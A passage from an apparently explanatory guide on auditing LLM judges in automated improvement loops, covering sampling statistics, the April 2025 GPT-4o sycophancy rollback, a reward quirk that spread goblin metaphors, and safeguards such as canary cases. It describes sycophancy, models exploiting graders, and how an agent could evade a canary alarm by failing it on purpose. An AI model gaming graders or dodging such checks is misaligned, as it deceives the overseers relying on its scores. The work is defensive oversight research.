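The judge's false-pass rate can rise even if its weights and instructions stay the same, because the loop changes the mix of mistakes in the answers. If the judge passes 90% of bad answers that quote an irrelevant clause and 5% of other bad answers, its false-pass rate rises from about 10% to 40% as the share of bad answers that quote one grows from 6% to 41%.

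If the retailer already suspects that clauses bias the judge, it can measure the judge's error rates separately for answers with and without a clause, correct each group's score and average the scores, weighted by group size. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* recommends this for features such as response length, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a similar grouping. Neither method helps with a feature that nobody has thought to record.

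A stale calibration occasionally produces an impossible corrected rate. With a false-fail rate of 0.10, a judge can't pass more than 90% of answers, sampling error aside, unless it also passes bad ones more often than it used to. A raw pass rate of 0.95 would give a corrected rate of 106%. In the table above, though, both corrected rates are plausible, and only new human labels can reveal the loss.

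### How many labels

To estimate a false-pass rate *q* to within a margin *e*, with 95% confidence, the retailer needs roughly this many bad answers:

1.96² × *q*(1 − *q*) / *e*²

For a rate near 0.10 and a margin of 5 points, the estimate requires about 138 bad answers (3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025). Good answers don't count toward that number, so if 30% of answers are bad, the retailer has to label about 460 random answers to find enough bad ones. If the loop works and the share of bad answers falls to 10%, it has to label about 1,380.

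A 5-point error in the false-pass rate shifts the corrected pass rate by only about 1.9 points when both error rates are 0.10 and 70% of answers are good, because the false-pass rate applies only to the 30% of answers that are bad.

An audit can be much smaller if it only needs to detect a large rise in the judge's false-pass rate. A random sample of 100 answers contains about 30 bad ones. The judge will have passed about three of them if its false-pass rate is still 0.10, and about twelve if the rate has risen to 0.40. If the retailer investigated whenever the judge had passed eight or more of 30 bad answers, it would catch a rise to 0.40 about 96% of the time and raise a false alarm less than 1% of the time. But it would miss a rise to 0.20 about three times in four, so an audit that doesn't trigger an investigation rules out only a large rise.

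### Two-stage sampling

The correction formula uses human labels only to estimate the judge's error rates. The labels also show how many of the labelled answers were good, and several newer methods use both kinds of information.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, treats the audit as a sample taken in two stages. The judge rates all *N* outputs, and people then rate a random *n* of them. The estimate takes the judge's ratings as a starting point and adjusts them by the differences between human and judge in the random subset. Rearranged, Kim's formula for the precision is:

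1/*n*\* = *R*²/*N* + (1 − *R*²)/*n*

Here *n*\* is the number of human labels that would give the same precision without a judge, and *R*² is the share of the variation in human ratings that the judge's ratings predict. With an *R*² of 0.70 and 2,000 judge ratings, 65 human labels give the same precision as 200 would alone.

The number of labels needed can't fall below *n*\*(1 − *R*²), which is 60 in this example, however many outputs the judge rates. A weak judge hardly helps. With an *R*² of 0.1, matching the precision of 100 labels alone takes 95 labels if the judge rates 200 outputs and 92 if it rates 400. With an *R*² of 0.8, the numbers of labels are 33 and 25.

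For the retailer's judge, the original table of 100 answers gives an *R*² of about 0.375. The retailer would therefore need about 130 labels to match 200, a useful saving but much smaller than the one in Kim's example. The retailer has to estimate *R*² from a pilot, and would collect too few labels if the estimate were too high.

*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites a result that when a judge is only as accurate as the model it evaluates, statistically removing its bias can at best halve the number of true labels required. This situation is common at the frontier, where no stronger model is available to act as judge.

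### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, follows the same idea and is easy to do by hand in its simplest form:

estimate = judge's pass rate on all outputs + average of (human label − judge's verdict) on the audited ones

Suppose the judge passes 72% of 10,000 answers. In a random human audit of 100 of them, the judge passed nine bad answers and failed seven good ones, so the humans passed two fewer answers than the judge did. The corrected estimate of the pass rate is 72% − 2% = 70%. A refined version of this method multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight between 0 and 1, so that a poor judge has less influence on the estimate.

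The three ways of using the retailer's 100 labels compare as follows, if the judge has graded a very large number of answers:

| Use of the labels | 95% interval, points either side |
|---|---:|
| Correct the judge's pass rate with its error rates | 11.6 |
| Average the labels and ignore the judge | 9.0 |
| Combine labels and verdicts, with the best weight | 7.1 |

Calibrated judges can perform worse than human labels in one study and reduce the number of labels needed in another because the studies combine the same components differently.

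The narrower interval requires labels from the same batch of outputs that the retailer wants to measure. Suppose the assistant improves to a true 85% and the judge's error rates don't change. The judge now passes 81%. The old two-point adjustment would give 79%, whereas the correction formula gives (0.81 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 85%. The correction formula is therefore the better choice for labels from an earlier cycle, and the prediction-powered estimate for fresh labels. If the judge's error rates have changed since the last audit, old labels give misleading results with either method.

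Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, applied the method to product search at Amazon to estimate the share of the top four results that were relevant to a query. With 30 human-labelled queries, the standard error was 4.45 points. Adding verdicts from Claude 3 Sonnet on 60,000 queries reduced it to 3.50, about as much as labelling 18 more queries would have. The verdicts cost $946, but using 3,000 queries instead of 60,000 worked almost as well.

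Divekar also reports a case from a production search system, where the method ranked three versions using 8,400 judge verdicts and 100 human labels, which took experts two hours. An A/B test on customers confirmed the order, and the winning version raised daily sales by about 4%. The judge overrated all three versions by similar amounts, so its uncorrected scores could not separate them. This is one case from the company that built the method, but the sales figures were measured independently of the judge.

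### Choosing which outputs to label

People should label a random sample, or a sample in which every output had a known chance of selection. An audit of only the answers that the judge failed, which seem most likely to contain problems, would miss every bad answer that the judge passed.

Complaints have a similar flaw, since customers rarely object to a mistake they welcome. Choi and colleagues calculate how little we can conclude from labels when nobody knows how the answers were chosen. If people label 10% of the answers and find 70% of those good, the true rate for all answers could be anywhere from 7% to 97%. Random selection allows the retailer to draw a conclusion about the other 90%.

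The retailer can give some outputs a higher chance of being labeled than others if it records those chances. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers concern expensive products. The retailer labels a random 50 of these and finds 30 bad. It labels a random 90 of the other 900 and finds 18 bad. The raw share of bad answers is 48 of 140, or 34%. Each label from the first group represents two answers and each from the second represents ten, so the weighted estimate is (30 × 2 + 18 × 10) / 1,000 = 24%. Weighting can't correct for outputs that had no chance of selection.

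In Kim's analysis, the most efficient design puts more human labels where the judge predicts people's ratings poorly. In one example, the judge's *R*² was 0.8 in one group of 500 outputs and 0.3 in another. Labelling 33 outputs from the first group and 61 from the second, 94 in total, matched 200 ordinary labels. Sampling both groups at the same rate would have taken about 101 labels, only about seven more. A poor split of 150 from the first group and 45 from the second needed 195.

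Auditors can also group outputs by the model's stated confidence, even though that confidence is often wrong. Choi and colleagues did this with GPT-5.5's MMLU-Pro answers and sampled randomly within each group. With 200 labels divided in proportion to group size, the typical error was 2.46 points, compared with about 2.8 for a plain random sample. Taking equal numbers from every group raised the typical error to 4.56 because it used up labels on small groups.

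An audit that concentrated on low-confidence answers and did not reweight them would miss confident mistakes. A loop is likely to produce such mistakes if its grader penalises expressions of doubt, as the reward models tested by Fein and colleagues did.

### Adaptive auditing

The chance of selection can also change as the audit goes along. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, describe a program that decides about each output as it arrives:

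1. One or more LLM judges score the output.
2. From earlier audits, the program estimates how uncertain the human label is, given those scores.
3. It sets a higher chance of an audit for more uncertain outputs, but never lets the chance fall below a fixed minimum.
4. A random draw decides whether a person labels the output. If so, the label's weight is one divided by the chance of selection.

The minimum matters because the judges may all be wrong about an output that appears easy from their scores. The method also lets the developer check the result after every label and stop once the interval is narrow enough. With an ordinary interval, deciding when to stop based on the results makes the stated confidence too high.

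On Chatbot Arena, the program needed about 870 labels to get an interval 10 points wide, 21% fewer than the roughly 1,100 needed by the best rival method. That comparison covers only methods that allow repeated looks. A developer who fixes the sample size beforehand and looks once can get an ordinary 95% interval of the same width from at most 385 random labels. Adaptive auditing is therefore worth the extra labels mainly when the retailer doesn't know in advance when it will need to decide.

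*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most prediction-powered methods assume a sampling plan that does not depend on earlier results. A developer who uses earlier results to decide what to sample next can't rely on the confidence interval from an ordinary formula.

Gao, Hu and colleagues also assume all the outputs come from one unchanging source. In a feedback loop, each newly deployed version of the assistant breaks that assumption, so the retailer should either freeze the assistant during an audit or treat each version's outputs as a separate population.

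### How often to audit

None of these studies tests an audit schedule, but judge errors change when the system changes, which suggests scheduling audits by number of cycles rather than by calendar time. A monthly audit would come after five cycles in the retailer's slow, expert-graded loop and after 28 in its fast one. Cursor's Tab model can change every two hours, so up to about 84 versions could be released between weekly audits.

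Each rise in the false-pass rate creates a false gain in the corrected score:

false gain = share of bad answers × rise in false-pass rate / (1 − *f* − *q*)

The denominator still uses the old rates. Suppose both are 0.10, 30% of answers are bad and the false-pass rate rises by one percentage point per cycle. The corrected score then overstates the assistant's improvement by about 0.375 points per cycle. If the retailer can tolerate a false gain of 3 points, it should audit at least every eight cycles.

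The retailer won't know the rate of drift at first, so it could start cautiously with a 100-answer alarm audit after every cycle, then leave longer gaps once several audits have shown little movement. Frequent audits make false alarms more likely. If each test has a 0.8% chance of a false alarm, repeating it over the 57 cycles that the fast loop completes in 60 days gives roughly a one in three chance of at least one.

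Drift can also be sudden. When the retailer's optimiser added an instruction to quote a clause in every answer, the biased judge's false-pass rate rose from 30% to 100% in one cycle. A large change therefore needs an audit before release, regardless of the audit schedule. One way to measure the size of a change is to run the old and new versions on a fixed set of questions and count how many answers differ in substance.

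A full audit of several hundred labels makes sense in these cases:

- The developer retrains the assistant or rewrites much of its prompt.
- The judge's model, instructions or reference material changes.
- The company's policy changes, or customers start asking different kinds of questions.
- An alarm audit, or one of the warning signs inside the loop, suggests that the judge has stopped working properly.

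A judge that runs on a hosted model may change when the provider updates the model, so the retailer should record the exact version it calibrated.

### Blind labels

Annotators should not know what the judge decided or which version of the assistant wrote each answer. When they compare two versions, a program should randomize the order of the answers. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), the annotators were graduate students familiar with language model evaluation, and they did not know which candidate was which.

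Showing labellers the judge's verdict makes the judge look more accurate than it is. In the retailer's table, the judge passed nine of 30 bad answers. Suppose labellers see each verdict and wrongly agree with the judge on three of those nine. The audit then records 27 bad answers, of which the judge passed six, a false-pass rate of 22% instead of 30%. The retailer's records also list the other three bad answers as good.

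### Errors in the human labels

Most of these methods assume that human labels are correct, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* acknowledges. Small errors in the labels can cause large errors in the false-pass rate, because good answers usually outnumber bad ones.

Return to the judge whose error rates are both 10%, with 70% of answers truly good. Suppose the labellers get 5% of answers wrong, at random and independently of the judge. Out of 1,000 answers:

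| | Labelled bad | Of these, passed by the judge |
|---|---:|---:|
| Truly bad | 285 | 28.5 |
| Truly good, mislabelled | 35 | 31.5 |
| Total | 320 | 60 |

The audit measures a false-pass rate of 19% (60/320) when the true rate is 10%, because more than half of the apparent false passes are good answers that the judge correctly passed and a person mislabelled as bad. If 95% of the answers were good, the same 5% labelling error would produce a measured rate of 50%. As a loop improves the answers, labelling errors can therefore make an accurate judge look unreliable.

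Rechecking the disagreements removes most of this error. In the example, the human and the judge disagree on 14% of answers, so an audit of 460 would leave about 64 to recheck. If an expert settles them all correctly, the measured false-pass rate falls to about 9.4%. The expert shouldn't know which label came from the judge.

Rechecking the cases where the human labeler and the judge disagree can't reveal the mistakes they share. To find those, a second person who knows the policy well has to relabel a random sample of the cases where the labeler and the judge agreed.

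Some disagreements aren't mistakes, because two competent readers may differ on whether an answer is polite enough. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and LLMs ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 qualities, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. When the experts also disagree with one another about a quality, the retailer has to decide whose judgment to estimate, such as a typical customer's or the head of customer service's.

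### The objection that people like flattery too

Human labels are a doubtful standard if people, like the judge, prefer fluent or flattering answers. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on AI sycophancy describes how models may exploit quirks in human evaluators to look preferable without giving better responses. Labellers would then approve the same mistakes as the judge. Suppose the retailer's judge passed nine of 30 bad answers, and the labellers mistake six of those nine for good ones. They would record three false passes among 24 bad answers, a false-pass rate of 12.5%, when the true rate is 30%.

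The objection is strongest against quick reactions such as a thumbs-up. An auditor can have the policy open, enough time to read it and a narrower question to answer. Auditors asked "Does this passage support the answer?" are less likely to be swayed by an answer's charm than those asked "Which answer do you prefer?" The retailer can also mix in answers with planted defects to test the auditors in the same way as the judge.

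A judge's preference for longer answers is not always an error. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) examined SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human quality scores. Length had a correlation of 0.79 with those scores, and correcting the judge for length reduced its success at picking out the best summaries from 0.52 to 0.43. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* similarly warns that a correction can hide real improvements if it turns moderate differences into ties.

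The SummEval result doesn't fully answer the objection. Longer summaries may have been better because they covered more, or the people who scored them may have shared the judge's preference for length. A correlation with human scores can't separate these explanations, but auditors can do so by checking an outcome that doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, such as whether the shop accepted the return. Where no such outcome exists, as with advice on a personal decision, even careful human auditors may share some of the judge's bias, and collecting more labels won't remove it.

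### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI withdrew it within days and explained the failure in two posts.

The first, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) explained that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a further reward signal in training. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers.

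Before release, the company's automated evaluations, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good. In A/B tests, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy specifically.

The A/B tests were a weaker check than they appeared. They relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and users' ratings had also become part of the reward. If people rate agreeable answers highly, training rewards agreement and the A/B test then counts it as an improvement.

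Several of OpenAI's expert testers talked to the model before launch and reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI released the update despite these impressions because its numbers were favourable and users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

The company watched early usage over the weekend, and by Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's instructions late that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

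The testers' comments did not come from a random, blind audit. The posts don't report how many testers had concerns, or how often testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out well, so it is hard to know how much weight the warning deserved. An audit with a specific question, such as whether the model agrees with users who are wrong, would have given OpenAI firmer evidence. But the release process also had no rule requiring anyone to act on the warning. The evaluations that could block a launch mostly covered malicious users and severe risks, while those for problems such as deception were mainly used to track progress.

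OpenAI changed that rule. It promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception and unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and let some users try new versions early.

An audit can protect users only if a bad result stops the release. The retailer should decide beforehand which results will stop it and who has the authority to enforce that decision. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) proposes a pass-or-fail test that could serve as the rule. The test estimates the judge's error rates from a small set of human labels, accounts for the uncertainty in those estimates, and sets a fixed limit on the probability of one kind of wrong decision, such as approving a version that falls short of the target. For example, the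 retailer could require strong evidence that at least 70% of the new version's answers are truly good, and keep the old version if the audit doesn't provide it.

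## Repairing a loop whose grader has failed

Suppose an audit after cycle 40 finds that the retailer's judge passes 40% of bad answers, up from 10% at the last full audit, after cycle 24. Sixteen cycles of changes were based on verdicts that can't be trusted, and the assistant may have learned from some of those verdicts.

### The order of work

1. *Stop accepting changes.* The loop should also stop adding passed answers to its training data and reference answers, because each addition makes the clean-up larger.
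2. *Find the first affected cycle.* An expert labels a sample of saved answers from cycle 32, then from cycle 28 or 36 depending on the result, and so on. Four samples are enough to search 16 cycles, provided the fault stayed in the loop once it had appeared. If the audit has already shown that irrelevant policy clauses fool the judge, a program can count clauses in every cycle's answers at almost no cost.
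3. *Return to the last version that passed an audit*, here version 24. The version with the highest score is a poor choice because the faulty judge awarded the score. A small audit can miss a moderate rise in the false-pass rate, so the retailer may want to go back further if mistakes are expensive.
4. *Set aside the data that the faulty grader selected.* This includes training examples, preference pairs and reference answers from the first affected cycle onwards. Some of it will be sound, and an expert can clear it later.
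5. *Repair the grader and measure it again*, using answers that played no part in the repair.
6. *Restart, with more frequent audits at first.* The discarded edits can go back in as candidates for the repaired grader to score, so the retailer doesn't lose the useful ones.

Nobody appears to have tested this sequence as a whole, but there is evidence for several of the steps.

### Why repairing the grader is not enough

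A repaired judge scores future answers correctly, but it does not undo changes already made to the assistant. If the assistant's instructions require it to quote a clause in every answer, that requirement stays until someone deletes it. If the retailer retrained the model, the habit is in its weights, and the next model trained on the saved examples will learn it too.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models developed a mostly harmless habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI eventually traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward tended to score answers containing a creature word higher than answers to the same problem without one.

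The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. But during training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt as in samples with it. Model-written answers also went into later training data, and a search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning examples found many mentions of goblins.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had the Nerdy personality, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool to suppress the mentions.

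The retailer should set aside everything the faulty judge selected, not only the examples that look wrong, because a word search can find mentions of goblins but not answers that leave out the restocking fee.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested whether a better grader can repair a model that has already exploited a worse one. In each of four training rounds, they collected new preference labels on the current model's answers, trained a new reward model on them and optimised the language model against it. A larger reward model stood in for the human labellers and provided the measure of true quality.

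Some runs began every round from the original model, and others continued from the model the previous round had produced. The runs that continued overoptimised again in the second round and did not recover, with average true reward no higher than zero in the third and fourth. Runs that combined their labels in the same way but returned to the original model improved in every round. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to prolonged training, which had made the model's answers so alike that the new grader had few differences to compare. Starting from a point between the original and the latest model worked better than continuing from the latest, but the most damaged runs still did not recover.

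These models were small (410 million parameters), and no people judged the answers. Returning to the original model also discards real improvements. Restoring the last audited version should keep more of them, but the study did not test this.

### Six attempts to fix a judge

The obvious way to repair an LLM judge is to rewrite its instructions. Wahi tried this over six rounds with a judge that rated 54 code directories from 1 to 5. The table shows how often the judge gave exactly the reference rating and how far off it was on average. The third column gives the percentages in Wahi's report as whole numbers of directories.

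| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Directories matched | Exact agreement | Average error |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of each score | 24 | 44.4% | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score limits for memory leaks in server code | 25 | 46.3% | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for a similar leak in interface code | 23 | 42.6% | 0.72 |
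| 6 | Reasons before the score | 28 | 51.9% | 0.57 |

Four rounds of rewriting did not improve exact agreement. One of the judge's mistakes suggests why. A code library contained production passwords, and its error handling silently discarded every error. The judge gave it 4 out of 5 and praised the error handling as defensive. The judge's assessment covered the faulty code but got it wrong, so an instruction to look more carefully would probably not have helped.

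In the sixth round, the rubric stayed the same, but the grader had to give its reasons before the score. A language model generates each word based on the ones before it, so when the score comes first, the explanation tends to justify the score already given.

The improvement from 42.6% to 51.9% means the judge matched the reference on five more of the 54 directories, but only three more than with the original prompt. Both differences exceed the one case by which Wahi's repeated runs usually varied, so the gain may well be real. Changing the order takes almost no effort, so it is worth trying, but the judge's ratings still differed from the reference on 26 directories.

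Senior engineers supplied the reference ratings for only 15 directories. The ratings for the other 39 came from a model tuned to fall within 0.3 points of the engineers' ratings on average. Some of the gain could therefore reflect closer agreement with that model rather than with the engineers.

Wahi also reports a prompt that reached 80% agreement on the 15 directories used to tune it, but only 51.9% on all 54. If it still matched 12 of the original 15, it matched 16 of the other 39, or 41%. The prompt may have overfitted the small tuning set, but the change of labeller could also explain part of the drop. Either way, the 80% would have been a poor guide to the judge's performance in the loop.

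### Checks that the judge cannot overrule

Rewriting the rubric had failed, so Wahi limited what an LLM's verdict could decide. The new system divides the work among four agents. A critic diagnoses failures but isn't allowed to write prompt text. An optimiser drafts an edit but can't test or apply it. A reviewer approves or rejects the edit. Only the coordinating agent can open files, run tests and change the prompt, so the other three can't see any answer key.

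Before the reviewer sees an edit, a program checks it against fixed rules. It normally rejects any edit that adds more than one example, changes more than two instructions, tells the agent to read files or run commands, or breaks the required output format. The reviewer can't reverse a rejection. If the program and the reviewer both accept an edit, the system applies it, repeats the tests and undoes the edit if the pass rate has fallen.

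The held-out cases are fixed at the start. The coordinator sees only the overall pass rate on these cases, not which ones failed, so the optimiser can't write rules for individual cases. Test sets with fewer than 20 cases have no held-out set.

The system also includes *canary cases*, which no legitimate answer can pass, so a perfect score triggers an investigation. For example, the retailer could add a question whose reference answer gives a returns window of 3,000 days. If an assistant passes, it probably had access to the answer key, or the judge is passing answers regardless of their content.

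Over about 50 cycles on ten test sets, these safeguards rejected or reversed 13 changes:

| Reason | Changes |
|---|---:|
| The pass rate fell after the edit | 6 |
| The edit told the agent to read files or run commands | 3 |
| The edit added too many examples | 2 |
| The edit replaced the rubric with a placeholder | 1 |
| The agent passed a canary case | 1 |

The reviewer had approved all six of the edits that lowered the pass rate, including one that cut it from 88.9% to 33.3%, so reading an edit was evidently a poor substitute for testing it. The two rejections for too many examples are weaker evidence about the optimiser, because its instructions allowed three examples while the program allowed only one.

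The most serious gap is that the final test can still depend on an LLM judge. The edit that filled explanations with boilerplate raised the judge's score, so a rule that reverses edits only when the score falls would have kept it. A fixed rule also doesn't help when the judge gets the severity of an error wrong. In one case, an agent correctly flagged an illegal 36-month contract term, but the judge failed it for missing a stray semicolon.

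The reviewer is also an LLM, and the optimiser can revise a rejected edit up to three times using the reviewer's earlier objections, so a later draft may win approval without being a better edit. The program catches only the forbidden phrases on its list, and an agent could avoid setting off the canary alarm by deliberately failing the canary case. Wahi acknowledges these gaps. The comparison with an ordinary optimiser is left to a companion paper, so the 13 interventions don't show how much better the finished agents were.

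The fixed rules are still worth having because they use almost no compute. In one run on 100 cases, diagnosing, drafting and reviewing took about 15,000 tokens, while testing took about 45 million. Rejecting a faulty edit before testing saves nearly all the tokens the cycle would use.

### Removing a known bias from a reward model

A developer who can see inside a reward model can sometimes remove a bias without retraining it. Fein and colleagues work with the list of numbers that the model computes just before it produces a score. To correct a length bias, they collect correct answers in short and long versions, average the numbers for each group and subtract one average from the other. The difference gives a direction, **p**, that tracks length. They then remove that direction from the numbers, **h**, for every new answer:

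corrected **h** = **h** − (**p** · **h**)**p**

Suppose a model represents each answer with only two numbers, one for length and one for correctness, and adds them to get a score. A long wrong answer with the numbers (4, 1) scores 5 and beats a short right answer with (1, 3), which scores 4. Once the correction sets the length number to zero, the right answer wins by 3 to 1.

The method needs only about 500 examples from most of the datasets. One reward model picked a correct answer over a wrong one 81.2% of the time at ordinary length, but only 56.2% of the time when the correct answer was padded. The correction raised these figures to 81.9% and 75.5%. It also nearly eliminated the penalty for expressing doubt and reduced position bias in some models.

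In the oldest model, which had mainly rewarded length, the correction cut accuracy on padded answers from 83.7% to 46.6%, about the same as guessing. A developer should therefore measure a corrected grader's overall accuracy as well as its bias.

On RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3% when the corrections were combined. Fein and colleagues do not consider this a meaningful loss, though their test allowed a drop of up to 5 points. When the length-corrected models chose the best of 64 answers to school maths problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

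The researchers could not use the method to correct sycophancy, because reducing agreement with users who were wrong also reduced agreement with users who were right or caused other problems. A preference for particular models' writing styles also appears too entangled with content for such a simple correction. The method also needs access to the model's internal numbers, so the retailer can't apply it to a judge it rents through a provider's interface.

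### Adding more judges

A panel of judges helps only if its members make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measures this with a formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

Here *k* is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. If the judges err independently, ρ is 0 and the panel counts as *k* votes, but if they always err together, ρ is 1 and the panel counts as one vote.

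Kohli asked nine models from seven families to decide how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would have shared fewer than one such mistake. With a correlation of 0.39 between judges, adding more similar judges can't raise a panel above about 2.6 effective votes.

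In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) used newer models and found that the more accurate ones shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies and were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one benchmark, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used a panel to check product labels for online shops, found an average correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families.

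| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Kohli: seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*: several families and prompts | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five open models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues: six frontier and five open models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

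Effective votes measure how independent the judges are, not how accurate the panel is. The three-model panel was right on 93.3% of one dataset and the mixed panel of 11 on 91.5%, but on a second dataset the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%. Kohli's panel roughly tied with its best member on one task and did worse on two others, by 6.5 and 2.5 points, whereas the panel in *SynthAVE* beat every member. Weaker judges can outvote a stronger one, so the retailer needs some human labels to check whether a panel beats its best judge.

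A panel can also make a small difference between two versions look more certain than it is. Ten judges who each compare the versions on the same 100 questions produce 1,000 votes, but they still cover only 100 questions. In up to 28% of the comparisons that Hossain and colleagues ran, treating every vote as separate evidence produced a significant result that disappeared when they counted each question once.

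When judges are lenient, letting a minority of them fail an output can be more accurate than a majority vote. *Beyond Consensus* used 14 judges to estimate how much of the feedback written by each of six models was valid. The worst single estimate was off by 17.6 points, and the worst majority-vote estimate was off by 14.8. After the researchers repaired missing and badly formatted verdicts, a majority vote was off by at most 4.8 points, and a rule that failed an output if at least four judges objected was off by at most 2.8.

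That rule still caught only 30.9% of the invalid feedback. It estimated the overall rate well because its false passes and false fails partly cancelled out, but a loop that trained on the outputs the rule passed would have learned from most of the bad ones. Choosing four as the threshold also required human labels. A statistical correction based on five sets of human-labelled outputs reduced the largest error to 1.2 points, but like other calibrations it fails when the judges' error rates change.

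### Adding fresh labels and real outcomes

New labels help most when they cover answers the current system produces, because an older grader may not have been trained on the kinds of mistakes those answers contain. In experiments by Wolf and colleagues, training each new reward model on all the labels collected so far worked better than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample. Part of the advantage may come from having more labels. Averaging the old and new reward models did no better overall than using the newest alone, though some ways of combining them improved when the reward models were larger. Gains faded after three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after four.

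Fresh data can also go directly into the generator's training. In the earlier toy example, the grader preferred repair estimates that were 3 days too long, and each cycle closed 30% of the distance to that preference. Suppose the retailer now adds enough real repair times to close some of the distance to the truth as well:

new error = old error + 0.3 × (3 − old error) − *a* × old error

With no real data, *a* is 0 and the error settles at 3 days. It settles at 2.25 days when *a* is 0.1 and at 1.5 days when *a* is 0.3. Halving the grader's bias at that point would halve the error to 0.75 days. In this model, real data reduces the error caused by a biased grader but doesn't eliminate it, so the retailer gains from both adding the data and repairing the grader.

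The best standard for correcting the grader is a real outcome, such as the date a repair was finished or the shop's decision on a return. But there is no such outcome for customers who stayed away because the assistant wrongly told them not to come, so a person still needs to read a random sample of the conversations in which it gave that advice.
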